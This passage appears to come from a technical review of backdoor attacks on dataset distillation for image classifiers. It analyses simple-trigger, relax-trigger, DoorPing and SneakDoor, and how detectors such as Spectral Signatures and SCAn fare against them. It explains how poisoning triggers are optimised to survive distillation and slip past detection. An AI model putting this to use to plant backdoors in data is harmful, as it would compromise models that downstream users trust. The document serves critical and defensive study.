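Such a trigger might not need any poisoning. A model trained only on the clean dog and the clean plane gives the triggered dog an output of (0.8 − 0.5)/1.1 = 0.27, which is positive, so it already classifies the triggered dog as a plane. The trigger then works as an adversarial example, like the ones that may account for some of SneakDoor's success. Low conflict and projection losses are not enough to distinguish such a trigger from a real backdoor.

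### Simple-trigger

Chung and colleagues derive simple-trigger from Theorem 3 alone. A solid patch gives all triggered images the same pixels in the area it covers. As the patch grows, the images can differ in fewer places, so the largest distance Γ between them shrinks and the limit on the generalisation gap falls. This reasoning holds for any pattern inside the patch. They choose plain white, and the final patch covers the entire image.

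But Γ shrinks slowly as the patch grows. If images can differ equally at every pixel, Γ is proportional to the square root of the uncovered area. An 8×8 patch on a 32×32 image then reduces Γ by only 3%, and a 16×16 patch by 13%. On CIFAR-10, most of the rise in ASR they measured had occurred by 8×8, so the change in Γ can hardly be the main cause. Their conflict loss explains the rise better. A larger white patch usually makes a triggered image less similar to its clean original, so the model can more easily give the two images different labels.

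A full-size opaque trigger turns every input into the same white picture, which trivially makes all three parts of the error small. The largest distance between triggered images is zero, there is little conflict because real photographs are not blank, and one synthetic image is enough to teach the rule. A model gives identical inputs identical labels, so the ASR in any one run must be 0 or 1.

The full-size trigger is a poor model of a practical backdoor. A trigger is dangerous when a person still sees a stop sign but the model classifies the image as something else. An attacker who can replace the entire image with a white square could just as easily replace it with a photograph of the target class. The full-size trigger is a limiting case that illustrates the theorem, and the smaller patches are closer to a real attack.

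### Relax-trigger

Relax-trigger keeps the original image visible. It applies a mask of 0.3 across the whole image, so each pixel of the triggered image is 70% original and 30% trigger.

Chung and colleagues state that this mask reduces Γ to 0.3 of its former value. Their formula for inserting the trigger gives a different answer. For two photographs x and x′ with the same trigger t,

(0.7x + 0.3t) − (0.7x′ + 0.3t) = 0.7(x − x′)

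The trigger cancels, and the distance between the images shrinks to 0.7 of what it was. Because of the mistake, the paper overstates how much a transparent trigger narrows the gap. The correct figure strengthens the paper's case for relax-trigger, which is that a transparent trigger gains too little from the generalisation gap and has to reduce the other two losses as well.

They therefore search for the trigger that minimises

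Σ_i Σ_j |α_ij|² ‖r_i‖² + ρ ‖Y − K[K + NλI]⁻¹Y‖²

The first term is the bound on the projection loss, the second is the conflict loss without its constant 1/N, and ρ sets the balance between them. Both terms depend on the trigger because changing it alters the triggered images and therefore the similarities in K.

The first term also depends on a synthetic set. Finding the best set for every candidate trigger would bring back the nested search that KIP removed. Chung and colleagues avoid this by distilling the clean data once and holding the result fixed while they adjust the trigger. The term is then low if the clean distilled images can already represent most of what a model would learn from the poisoned data. Once the trigger is ready, they distill the poisoned data in the ordinary way, whereas DoorPing recomputes its trigger throughout distillation.

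Holding the clean set fixed makes the first term the corrected version of Theorem 2. Relax-trigger therefore rests on a sound inequality, although the published theorem does not support it. The estimate is also pessimistic, because the later distillation can move the synthetic images to accommodate the trigger. The inequality does not establish Chung and colleagues' claim that their choice guarantees a CTA similar to that of the clean distilled set. It only limits how much the best synthetic set loses, and the limit may be far above the actual loss.

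The published search algorithm works on random batches instead of using the full formula, which would require a similarity table with more than 2.5 billion entries for 50,500 images. A small batch contains fewer pairs of similar images with different labels than the whole dataset does, so it may understate the conflict.

### How much the theory explains

The theory deals with squared error, while an attacker cares about labels. The two are connected in one direction. If the correct output is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others, a model can only choose a wrong class when its squared error is at least 0.5. It follows that

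ASR ≥ 1 − 2 × (average squared error on triggered images)

An average error of 0.1 would guarantee an ASR of at least 0.8, but a large error does not guarantee failure. In the two-image example with the faint trigger, the conflict loss was 0.83, but the model still classified both images correctly because its outputs of −0.09 and +0.09 had the correct signs. A trigger must survive if the three limits are low enough, but high limits do not mean it will be lost, so they do not explain why Liu and colleagues' white patch usually disappeared.

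In realistic settings, the theory's limits on error are too high to guarantee that a trigger survives. The clean KIP model for CIFAR-10 with ten images per class had an accuracy of about 43%. If it does about as well on the source images, it misclassifies about 57% of them, with an average squared error of at least 0.29. With 500 triggered images, the factor of 101 raises the limit on their error to about 29, but a guarantee requires a limit below 0.5. Chung and colleagues write that an attacker usually keeps the number of triggered images far below the number of clean ones, but their formal definition for relax-trigger includes a triggered copy of every clean image. That would lower the factor to 2, but the highest ASR the theory could guarantee would still be only about 0.43, so the evidence that relax-trigger works has to come from experiments.

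The decomposition also holds the numbers of clean and triggered images fixed, so it does not describe how the backdoor grows with the poisoning ratio. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies that question for kernel ridge regression without distillation. For m nearly identical poisoned images, the change in the model's output on a triggered input is proportional to

m/(nλ + m)

when each image's similarity to itself is 1 and n is the total number of training images. With nλ = 100, ten poisoned images give 0.09, a hundred give 0.5 and a thousand give 0.91. The effect at first grows in proportion to the number of poisoned images and then levels off. This fits the general finding that a higher poisoning ratio strengthens a weak trigger. The formula assumes that the poisoned images dominate the model's output near the trigger, which is most plausible for a full-size opaque trigger,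 where they are exact copies of one another.

#### Networks that change their own features

A fixed kernel sets the similarity between an image of a dog and its triggered copy before training starts. This is accurate for neural networks in the limit of infinite width. Ordinary networks learn new features as they train, and those features can make the two images more or less similar.

Granziol measured this change in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned images. For each of the nine other classes, the average features of clean images were 5.1 to 6.2 away from the target class average. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. The network had learned to map triggered images from every class into a small region near the target class. A fixed kernel cannot do this, because training changes only the weights α_i, not the similarities.

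Feature learning could make a trigger easier or harder to distill. Learned features might bring a conspicuous trigger close to the target class, so the small set would need to express less than it would under a fixed kernel. However, Granziol's network learned those features from the full poisoned dataset, while a downstream model has to learn them from a few synthetic images. A set that is adequate for a fixed kernel may not be enough for that. Theoretical work on distillation has begun to consider learned features, as in *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026).

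Chung and colleagues also analyse only distillation algorithms that, like KIP and DD, minimise the trained model's error on the source data. DC and distribution matching have other objectives, so neither is designed to find the synthetic set with the lowest projection loss. A trigger with low conflict and projection losses may still survive those algorithms, but the inequalities do not imply that it will.

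## Experiments that test the kernel theory

Most of the evidence for simple-trigger and relax-trigger comes from experiments that Chung and colleagues ran with KIP. Both triggers worked very well when the downstream model was the kernel model that KIP distils for. When the user trained a neural network instead, small white patches often stopped working, while relax-trigger lost less of its effectiveness. Some of the published accuracies for neural networks are too high to be genuine test results.

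### White patches of five sizes

Chung and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, with all images at 32 by 32 pixels. They distilled each dataset with the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network and ran every setting three times. The table shows the averages for ten distilled images per class, or 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 430 for GTSRB.

| White patch | Share of image covered | CIFAR-10 ASR (%) | CIFAR-10 CTA (%) | GTSRB ASR (%) | GTSRB CTA (%) |
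|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 42.55 | – | 69.27 |
| 2×2 | 0.4% | 65.73 | 41.78 | 74.14 | 67.06 |
| 4×4 | 1.6% | 90.59 | 41.53 | 81.46 | 67.01 |
| 8×8 | 6.3% | 98.29 | 41.46 | 89.63 | 66.98 |
| 16×16 | 25% | 99.94 | 41.55 | 98.43 | 67.10 |
| 32×32 | 100% | 100.00 | 41.70 | 100.00 | 67.56 |

The backdoor lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and about two on GTSRB, whatever the size of the patch. Distilling fifty images per class instead of ten raised the ASR of the smallest patch on CIFAR-10 to 82.36%, but hardly changed the results for patches of 8×8 pixels or larger.

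The trigger of four white pixels worked far better here than in most of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where three of the four CIFAR-10 settings gave an ASR below 14%. KIP may preserve small patches better than DD and DC do, but the share of poisoned images may also have been much higher in these experiments. Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the source data, while Chung and colleagues give no ratio in their experimental settings. Their printed pseudocode draws equal numbers of clean and triggered images at each step, although it also lists a mixing ratio among its inputs. If the experiments followed those steps, half of the data carried the trigger. The white patch used by Liu and colleagues also worked very well at that ratio in some settings.

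#### What the 100% figure measures

The opaque 32×32 trigger turns all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the same white picture, so the ASR of each run can only be 0% or 100%. The average of 100% therefore summarises three yes-or-no results, not 30,000 separate classifications. Three successes in three runs are weak evidence of reliability, because a trigger that worked in only 37% of runs would still succeed in all three about 5% of the time.

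Chung and colleagues repeated the test with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 images per class on both datasets and report 100% success each time, which makes the result more convincing. If each setting had three runs, all thirty succeeded. KIP can evidently teach a kernel model, with high reliability, that a blank white image belongs to the target class. These runs do not show that the model can recognise a trigger on top of varied photographs. The evidence for that comes from the smaller patches, especially the 4×4 patch, which leaves more than 98% of the picture untouched and still reached 90.59% on CIFAR-10.

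### A transparent trigger, with and without optimisation

The fairest test of relax-trigger compares it with a plain white trigger. Chung and colleagues blended each trigger into the whole image at 30% opacity and distilled the poisoned data in the same way, so only the pattern differed.

| Source data | Distilled images | White, ASR (%) | White, CTA (%) | Relax-trigger, ASR (%) | Relax-trigger, CTA (%) |
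|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 75.92 | 41.40 | 100.00 | 41.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 75.79 | 42.98 | 100.00 | 43.64 |
| GTSRB | 430 | 62.74 | 67.02 | 95.26 | 68.73 |
| GTSRB | 2,150 | 62.65 | 70.28 | 95.08 | 71.54 |

Relax-trigger's 100% is a much stronger result than the opaque white square's. Each triggered test image keeps 70% of its original photograph, so the images still differ from one another, and the model assigned all of them to the target class in all three runs.

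The white trigger's results are further evidence against the idea that larger triggers succeed by reducing the distances between triggered images. This full-size trigger, at 30% opacity, shrinks those distances to 70% of their original values, while an opaque 2×2 patch leaves them almost unchanged, at 99.8%, so the white trigger should work clearly better. On GTSRB with 430 images it did worse, with an ASR of 62.74% against 74.14% for the 2×2 patch. On CIFAR-10 with 100 images it did better than the 2×2 patch but worse than the 4×4 one. The limit on the generalisation gap does not predict which trigger works better, so either the other two losses or something outside the theory must matter more.

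Relax-trigger's success fits the idea that low conflict and projection losses help a trigger survive. But Chung and colleagues don't publish values for these losses, so readers can't check whether triggers with lower losses had higher ASRs. They also don't include a random coloured pattern as a control. A white trigger at 30% opacity only makes a photograph paler, and some clean photographs are already pale, so almost any distinctive pattern might be easier to learn. Comparing relax-trigger with a random pattern, and with versions that minimise only one of the two losses, would show how much the theory contributes to its success. Testing the finished trigger on a model trained on a clean distilled dataset would show how much of the ASR comes from an adversarial effect that needs no poisoning.

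#### The same triggers without distillation

Chung and colleagues also trained a three-layer ConvNet directly on the poisoned source data, a comparison that Liu and colleagues did not make for their white patch. In that test, the transparent white trigger had an attack success rate of 95.50% on CIFAR-10 and 99.36% on GTSRB. After distillation to ten images per class, its rate fell to 75.92% on CIFAR-10 and 62.74% on GTSRB. The rate for relax-trigger rose from 99.80% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 99.82% to 95.26% on GTSRB.

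These results suggest that compression weakened the plain trigger but had little effect on the optimised one, as the theory predicts. However, the model also changed, from a ConvNet to kernel ridge regression. Some of the plain trigger's drop in effectiveness may come from the kernel, which cannot learn new features to detect it. Fitting the kernel model to the undistilled poisoned data, or at least to a sample small enough to compute, would separate the two effects.

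A test on larger images adds little, because few users would deploy the models it produced. Chung and colleagues picked ten ImageNet classes at random and resized the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels. Both triggers reached an ASR of 100%, but the models' CTA was only 15% to 17%, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Whether a larger trigger costs accuracy

Liu and colleagues concluded that an attacker faces an "inevitable trade-off" because a larger patch leaves less room in the synthetic images for information about the original classes. They tested patches of 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 pixels and calculated the correlation between patch size and CTA in 32 combinations of dataset, network, algorithm and attack. The correlation was negative in 23 and positive in nine, with an average of −0.370. Chung and colleagues found no such trade-off under KIP and gave the disagreement as a reason for developing their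 theory.

The trend in the earlier experiments is probably real. If patch size had no effect and the combinations were independent, 23 or more negative correlations would occur only about 1% of the time. But the correlations measure how consistently accuracy falls and don't show the size of the loss. Each was calculated from three patch sizes, and even a steady decline of a tenth of a point would give a value of −1. The actual losses varied widely. For NaiveAttack with DD and AlexNet, the CTA fell from 64.6% to 58.2% on CIFAR-10 between the smallest and largest patches, but only from 42.8% to 42.3% on STL10. Liu and colleagues describe the decline as slight in most cases and acceptable, although Chung and colleagues cite it as a significant drop.

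Over the same range of sizes, the KIP model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.25 points with 100 distilled images and by 0.04 points with 500, both within the variation between runs. The two groups therefore disagree about how much accuracy falls in certain settings, but their results do not directly contradict each other.

The difference most likely comes from the model. With a fixed kernel, a trigger patch in one corner has little effect on how the model compares the rest of two images. In a neural network, learned features that respond to the patch may replace some that would have helped with the ordinary task. The trigger could also disturb the few training steps that DD optimises its images for, which KIP does not have.

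The poisoning ratio is a less promising explanation. If Chung and colleagues used a higher ratio, their models should have lost more accuracy, since Liu and colleagues found that CTA generally fell as the ratio rose. Differences in the source data cannot be the whole explanation either, because both groups used CIFAR-10. Settling the matter would require distilling the same poisoned images with KIP and with DD, at one poisoning ratio and with patches from 2×2 up to 16×16.

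### Neural networks trained on the KIP images

Most users would train a neural network on a distilled set instead of fitting a kernel model. Chung and colleagues trained a ResNet this way before they tested any defences. The table compares the ResNet's ASR with the kernel model's for distilled sets with fifty images per class.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, kernel (%) | CIFAR-10, ResNet (%) | GTSRB, kernel (%) | GTSRB, ResNet (%) |
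|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 2×2 | 82.36 | 25.67 | 76.79 | 1.03 |
| White, 4×4 | 92.89 | 31.08 | 81.93 | 1.08 |
| White, 8×8 | 98.19 | 51.65 | 90.48 | 8.08 |
| White, 16×16 | 99.88 | 85.65 | 98.89 | 70.10 |
| Relax-trigger | 100.00 | 90.87 | 95.08 | 65.28 |

The small-patch backdoor worked on the kernel model but hardly at all on the ResNet. On GTSRB, the ResNet's ASR for the 4×4 patch was 1.08%, no better than chance in a dataset with 43 classes. Its CTA was 73.29%, slightly above the kernel model's 70.90%, so poor training does not explain the low ASR. This is direct evidence that a result for a fixed kernel does not guarantee what a network will learn from the same distilled images.

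Relax-trigger transferred better, but on GTSRB it failed on about a third of the test images. Smaller distilled sets also weakened it on CIFAR-10, where its ASR on the ResNet was 42.10% with ten images per class. Even the opaque white image had an average ASR of only 66.67% with 430 GTSRB images, which means that one of the three ResNets assigned it to a class other than the target.

Chung and colleagues also simulated a user who tries many randomly generated convolutional networks and keeps the best one. With fifty images per class from CIFAR-10, relax-trigger had an ASR of 86.23% and a CTA of 36.43%. In a test of continual learning, where a model learns one class after another, the CTA was at most 20.13%, so the ASRs from that test mean little.

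#### An accuracy of 95.96% from 500 images

In a separate test of transfer, Chung and colleagues trained a three-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain network without convolutions) and a three-layer ConvNet on the poisoned CIFAR-10 sets. For 500 images with the opaque white trigger, they report a CTA of 95.96% for the ConvNet. Their three-layer ConvNet reached only 70.02% when trained on the full poisoned dataset, and the ResNet trained on the 500 images reached 33.78%. The 95.96% figure is not credible as test accuracy because it is 26 points higher than the ConvNet's result on the full data.

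The published numbers contain a clue to what happened. All eight accuracies in this test are simple fractions, to within the last printed digit.

| Trigger | Distilled images | Network | CTA (%) | Matching fraction | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque white | 100 | MLP | 11.58 | 11/95 | 40.00 |
| Opaque white | 100 | ConvNet | 47.37 | 45/95 | 40.00 |
| Relax-trigger | 100 | MLP | 10.52 | 10/95 | 19.40 |
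| Relax-trigger | 100 | ConvNet | 64.21 | 61/95 | 81.80 |
| Opaque white | 500 | MLP | 48.08 | 238/495 | 40.00 |
| Opaque white | 500 | ConvNet | 95.96 | 475/495 | 100.00 |
| Relax-trigger | 500 | MLP | 44.24 | 219/495 | 78.28 |
| Relax-trigger | 500 | ConvNet | 93.13 | 461/495 | 82.80 |

The denominators are 5 × 19 and 5 × 99. Five is probably the number of runs, because an all-or-nothing trigger that succeeds in two runs out of five gives the reported ASR of 40% and standard deviation of 49 points. The CTAs would then come from tests on 19 images for the smaller sets and 99 for the larger ones. The standard deviations are consistent with this. For example, the first row reports 2.10 points, and four runs with two correct answers out of 19 and one run with three would give 2.1. Accuracies on the 10,000 real test images would be very unlikely to match such fractions in all eight rows.

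The test images look like a fifth of each distilled set (20 of 100 and 100 of 500) with one image missing. If so, the 95.96% measures how well a ConvNet labels synthetic images from the set itself, which is weak evidence of how well it labels real photographs. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Chung and colleagues do not comment on the figure. They mention evaluating on the same dataset, instead of the usual independent test set, in their search over network designs, but they do not say this about the transfer test.

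The figure can't be relied on as test accuracy unless Chung and colleagues confirm how they measured it. The ASRs in the table are uncertain too. Those for the 100-image sets are all multiples of 0.2, as averaging five runs on 100 triggered images would produce. Chung and colleagues conclude from this test that larger distilled sets may reduce the problem of transfer between networks. The ResNet results support that for relax-trigger on CIFAR-10 but not on GTSRB, where its ASR fell from 69.14% to 65.28% as the set grew.

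### Other distillation algorithms

The two triggers also worked with distillation algorithms other than KIP. Chung and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 and distilled it with FRePo, which applies kernel ridge regression to features learned by a neural network. A ConvNet trained on the result had an ASR of 83.10% and a CTA of 60.32% for simple-trigger with ten images per class, and an ASR of 81.61% and a CTA of 68.34% for relax-trigger with fifty. With distribution matching and an MLP as the downstream model, the ASR was between 76.04% and 77.03% for both triggers and both set sizes.

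These tests cannot have used the opaque full-size version of simple-trigger. Each run with that trigger gives an ASR of either 0% or 100%, and no small number of such runs averages to the reported 77.03%. The tests may have used the transparent version, whose ASR under KIP was similar. In that case, optimising the pattern gave no advantage under distribution matching, since simple-trigger scored slightly higher than relax-trigger at both set sizes.

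Yang and colleagues used both triggers as baselines for SneakDoor and found a large advantage for relax-trigger, which had the higher ASR in all thirty combinations of three distillation methods (distribution matching, IDM and DAM), five datasets and two networks. Their simple-trigger was not the opaque version either. An opaque trigger would give an ASR of 0% or 100% in each run, and many of simple-trigger's five-run averages, such as 59.0% on CIFAR-10 with ConvNet and plain distribution matching, cannot come from such results. These experiments are the best evidence that relax-trigger's advantage extends beyond KIP, and they come from a group with no stake in the theory. They don't show that the theory's two losses cause the advantage, because Yang and colleagues did not test a pattern optimised in some other way.

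Relax-trigger's ASR under these three algorithms rarely fell below 94% with ConvNet, but with AlexNetBN it was below 90% in nine of fifteen combinations and as low as 63.6%. Relax-trigger also reduced accuracy more than it had under KIP. With ConvNet and plain distribution matching, its CTA was below that of the ineffective white patch by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points on Fashion-MNIST. The accuracy guarantee that Chung and colleagues claimed therefore does not appear to hold under distribution matching.

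### A kernel analysis of stealth

Yang and colleagues provide a kernel analysis of their own, but it addresses a different question. It seeks to limit how much a poisoned distilled set can differ from a clean one, because a small difference would be hard to detect. Their main result is

MMD(S_clean, S_poison) ≤ L²ρ(Lαε + δ) / (λμ)

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the distance between the average features of the two sets. L limits how quickly features change when pixels change, and ρ is the poisoned share of the target class. The constants α and ε limit the alteration to each image. δ is the largest distance in feature space from a source-class image to its nearest neighbour in the target class. λμ is the strength of a penalty term in the distillation. The formula supports SneakDoor's strategy of making faint alterations to images from a class close to the target.

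The proof shows that each triggered image lies near some image of the target class, but this does not imply its conclusion that the averages of the two groups must also be close. For example, if half of the target class has a feature value of 0 and half has 10, while every triggered image has 0, then each triggered image coincides with a target image, but the triggered images average 0 and the target class averages 5. Distribution matching compares averages, so the poisoned data could noticeably change the distilled set even when the formula's limit is close to zero.

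A corrected limit would still not show whether the trigger survives, because the formula gives its lowest value, zero, when the attacker poisons no images and there is no backdoor. The experiments do not test the formula either, since it concerns the distilled images. Yang and colleagues measure stealth mainly by comparing triggered test photographs with the originals.

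## Tests of detectors that examine the distilled images

A user who receives a distilled set can use software to search it for poisoned images. The standard detectors were built for large datasets, where a few poisoned images stand apart from many clean ones with the same label. A distilled class may have only ten images, and distillation can spread the trigger's influence over all of them. The published tests mostly favour the attackers, but several detectors weakened some backdoors more than the papers' conclusions suggest.

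### Why a distilled class has no outliers

These detectors usually compare features instead of pixels. The user trains a network on the suspect data and records the features that the network computes for each image. If the network has learned a backdoor, images with the trigger share a feature that the other images of their class lack.

An example shows why this works on ordinary data. When an attacker poisons 1% of CIFAR-10, about 9% of the images in the target class carry the trigger. Suppose that the features of clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction, and that the trigger shifts an image's features by a distance d in one direction. If a share ε of the class carries the trigger, the variance in that direction is

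1 + ε(1 − ε)d²

With ε = 0.09 and d = 5, the variance along the trigger's direction is about 3, which is higher than in any other direction. The triggered images lie on average about 4.5 from the class mean along this direction, and the clean images about 0.5, so a detector can use this distance to separate the two groups.

Distillation adjusts the pixels of every synthetic image, so instead of 9% of the images being poisoned and the rest clean, each one can contain some information about the original class and some about the trigger. If all ten images have the same shift, ε = 1 and the extra variance is zero, however large d is. The class mean moves with the images, so none of them is an outlier.

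Having so few images makes detection difficult even if only one of the ten carries the trigger. Ten images can differ from their mean in at most nine independent directions, while a network's features usually have hundreds of dimensions. Some image will be the most extreme in some direction by chance.

The poison may spread beyond the target class, depending on the distillation method. DC and distribution matching work class by class, so source images containing the trigger mainly affect the synthetic images of the class they are labelled with. DD and KIP optimise the whole set at once, so a synthetic image of any class could contribute to the backdoor.

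An honest distiller who fears poisoned contributions is in a better position to detect them than the user is. Before distillation, the triggered source images are still separate and may number in the hundreds, as the detectors were designed to expect. Liu and colleagues and Chung and colleagues ran their detectors only after distillation, so their results are little evidence of how well this earlier check would work.

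### Four detectors

Spectral Signatures works much like the example above. For each class, it finds the direction in which the features vary most. Each image's outlier score is its squared distance from the class mean along that direction, and the user discards the images with the highest scores.

SPECTRE refines this method. It estimates the mean and spread of the clean images with statistics that a minority of outliers cannot distort much. It then rescales the features so that the trigger's direction stands out more, and computes a new outlier score.

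SCAn splits an image's features into an identity, which all images of a class share, and a variation, such as pose. It then tests whether two groups with different identities describe a class better than one group does. It flags a class as contaminated if the class's score exceeds e² (about 7.389).

Activation Clustering divides the images of each class into two clusters by their features. A cluster much smaller than the other is suspicious.

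All four methods look for two kinds of image under one label, so they have little to detect if every image in the class is a similar mixture.

### Results for DoorPing

Liu and colleagues tested three of these detectors on sets they had backdoored with DoorPing, the attack that updates its trigger throughout distillation. They used the same combinations of dataset, algorithm and network as in their main experiments.

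SCAn never flagged the target class. Its highest score, for Fashion-MNIST with DC and ConvNet, was 7.075, just below the threshold. Most scores were far lower, down to 0.015 for SVHN with DC and AlexNet. Liu and colleagues give scores only for the target class. Without scores for the other nine classes or for a clean distilled set, readers cannot tell whether 7.075 was unusually high or whether a lower threshold would have caught the backdoor without false alarms.

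Spectral Signatures gave backdoored images a lower average outlier score than clean ones in 11 of 16 settings, so it rated them as less suspicious. This happened in seven of eight settings with DD. On CIFAR-10 with DD and AlexNet, for example, backdoored images averaged 7.0 and clean ones 10.2. With DC it happened in four of eight settings, and some gaps were large. On SVHN with DC, backdoored images averaged 23.0 and clean ones 10.8 with ConvNet, but 4.2 and 15.9 with AlexNet. A user who doesn't know which images are poisoned could not tell whether high or low scores indicate a backdoor.

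Liu and colleagues had to change the test for SPECTRE because they regard every image in the target class as backdoored, which leaves no clean images in that class for comparison. They mixed equal numbers of backdoored and clean distilled images under the target label and measured how accurately SPECTRE distinguished them. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Algorithm and network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
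|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD, AlexNet | 60% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| DD, ConvNet | 90% | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| DC, AlexNet | 60% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| DC, ConvNet | 50% | 40% | 50% | 70% |

SPECTRE's average accuracy under DD was 61%, but its two perfect scores on SVHN reflect a real difference between the two groups of images, not luck. If each percentage describes ten images, as seems likely from the round numbers, guessing would produce a perfect score about once in a thousand tries. Under DC, SPECTRE's average accuracy was 55%, close to guessing.

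The difference may not have been the trigger. The backdoored and clean images presumably came from separate distillation runs, and two runs might produce distinguishable images even if neither contained a backdoor. Testing the detector on a mix of images from two clean runs would have controlled for this, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a test.

The equal mixture also makes the task unlike any a user would face. It is easier because it includes clean images of the target class, which a real poisoned set would not, but harder because the clean images are no longer a majority. In the earlier example with ε = 0.5, the triggered and clean images both lie 2.5 from the class mean, on opposite sides, so a detector cannot use distance from the mean to tell which group is poisoned. This could explain an accuracy well below 50%, such as the 20% on STL10, though one result that low among sixteen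 could also be chance.

Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against DoorPing. However, SPECTRE seems to have found a statistical trace of the attack in the distilled images in some settings, so their results don't show that DoorPing leaves none.

### Results for relax-trigger

In a more practical test of their own triggers, Chung and colleagues let each detector remove suspicious images from the distilled set, then trained a ResNet on the rest and measured its ASR and CTA. The detectors were SCAn, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and an adapted version of STRIP. STRIP normally filters a model's inputs, but the adapted version, which they call Strip, cleans the training set. STRIP blends an image with others and treats it as suspicious if the network's prediction hardly changes.

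The table shows the results for relax-trigger, the optimised transparent pattern. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the CTA, as percentages averaged over three runs.

| Source data and set size | No defence | SCAn | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 42.10 / 26.28 | 55.63 / 27.23 | 44.56 / 26.18 | 5.98 / 21.13 | 50.27 / 25.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 90.87 / 33.98 | 82.63 / 35.40 | 58.22 / 33.23 | 29.00 / 32.52 | 83.42 / 34.33 |
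| GTSRB, 430 | 69.14 / 37.49 | 53.68 / 36.86 | 28.27 / 23.91 | 25.09 / 13.39 | 50.50 / 30.88 |
| GTSRB, 2,150 | 65.28 / 75.40 | 70.51 / 82.47 | 61.81 / 65.84 | 26.01 / 39.95 | 63.77 / 72.43 |

Chung and colleagues write that relax-trigger can "evade all eight existing backdoor detection and cleansing methods" that they tested, four of which are other kinds of defence. That claim is too strong for Spectral Signatures, which cut the ASR from 90.87% to 29.00% on the set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, while the CTA fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Chung and colleagues dismiss several defences because the ASR stayed above 30% of its undefended value, and with Spectral Signatures it stayed at 32%.

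An ASR of 29% is still about three times what a clean ten-class model would score by chance, so the backdoor survived in a weaker form. But a user who ran Spectral Signatures as a routine precaution, without knowing that the set was poisoned, would have removed about two thirds of the attack's effect with almost no downside.

The same detector lowered accuracy substantially in other tests. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the ASR to 5.98%, below the chance level, but the CTA fell from 26.28% to 21.13%. On GTSRB, it reduced the ASR to about a quarter, but accuracy fell by 24 points with the smaller set and 35 points with the larger one. Few users would accept such a loss, and the conclusion of Chung and colleagues holds here.

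With Activation Clustering applied to the 500 distilled CIFAR-10 images, ASR averaged 58.22% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 38.26 points. These figures are possible only if ASR was below 8% in one run and above 67% in the other two. The detector therefore nearly eliminated the backdoor in one run but was much less effective in the others.

SCAn and Strip were the weakest against relax-trigger. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate (ASR) was higher after either detector was used than with no defence. A detector could cause this by discarding harmless images, which raises the share of poisoned images in the set. Differences between training runs could also explain part of the increase.

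#### White patches

Low ASRs for the smallest white patches cannot be used to judge the detectors, because the ResNet hardly learned these patches even without a defence. For a 2×2 patch and 100 CIFAR-10 images, the ASR was 13.98% with no defence and between 10.57% and 18.17% after each of the four detectors, all close to the chance level of 10%. A weak backdoor is also harder to detect, because a network that does not respond to the trigger does not compute features that reveal it.

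A detector can only be judged where the backdoor worked without a defense, so the table lists the six settings in which a patch that left part of the image visible had an ASR above 45% on the ResNet. Each cell gives the ASR and the CTA in percent.

| Source data, set size and patch | No defence | SCAn | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100, 16×16 | 81.29 / 25.90 | 49.66 / 26.39 | 55.26 / 25.85 | 40.03 / 24.03 | 41.36 / 26.22 |
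| CIFAR-10, 500, 8×8 | 51.65 / 32.00 | 37.45 / 30.78 | 35.99 / 29.57 | 12.77 / 28.46 | 15.94 / 28.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 500, 16×16 | 85.65 / 34.61 | 44.24 / 33.88 | 59.56 / 31.96 | 44.77 / 30.70 | 43.00 / 27.96 |
| GTSRB, 430, 8×8 | 47.53 / 38.89 | 2.85 / 21.48 | 8.25 / 28.60 | 8.60 / 12.86 | 8.69 / 34.96 |
| GTSRB, 430, 16×16 | 84.24 / 37.92 | 11.04 / 32.99 | 56.51 / 26.91 | 4.76 / 14.01 | 37.06 / 29.22 |
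| GTSRB, 2,150, 16×16 | 70.10 / 73.12 | 61.28 / 81.39 | 46.99 / 68.37 | 22.70 / 39.58 | 28.07 / 73.52 |

The average ASR fell in all 24 combinations of setting and detector. Several reductions came with little loss of accuracy. On the 500 CIFAR-10 images, SCAn roughly halved the ASR of the 16×16 patch and lowered the CTA by less than a point. On the larger GTSRB set, Strip cut the ASR from 70.10% to 28.07% with no loss of accuracy. The runs behind some averages again differed widely. Strip's average of 41.36% in the first row, for example, has a standard deviation of 40.18 points.

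Chung and colleagues don't discuss these rows. They judge the white trigger by its opaque full-size version, which can only succeed or fail completely in each run. They conclude from the set of 100 CIFAR-10 images that the defences that reduced the ASR also lowered the CTA by "over 7%". This is not true of SCAn, which lowered the CTA by 0.67 points, or about 2% of its value, although it stopped the trigger in only one of three runs.

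Strip did much better against the opaque trigger. On both CIFAR-10 sets and the larger GTSRB set, the trigger succeeded in all nine undefended runs but in none of the nine runs on data cleaned by Strip. The CTA fell by 3.3 and 6.9 points on the CIFAR-10 sets and rose by 9.3 points on GTSRB. An attack that uses a blank white input is unrealistic, but these results contradict the general conclusion that the defences fail against it.

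Relax-trigger resisted the detectors better than the white patches did. Its attack success rate fell clearly in some settings but rose in others, while the rate for the white patches fell in every setting. But Spectral Signatures still weakened both kinds of trigger in every setting where the triggers had worked.

#### Missing controls

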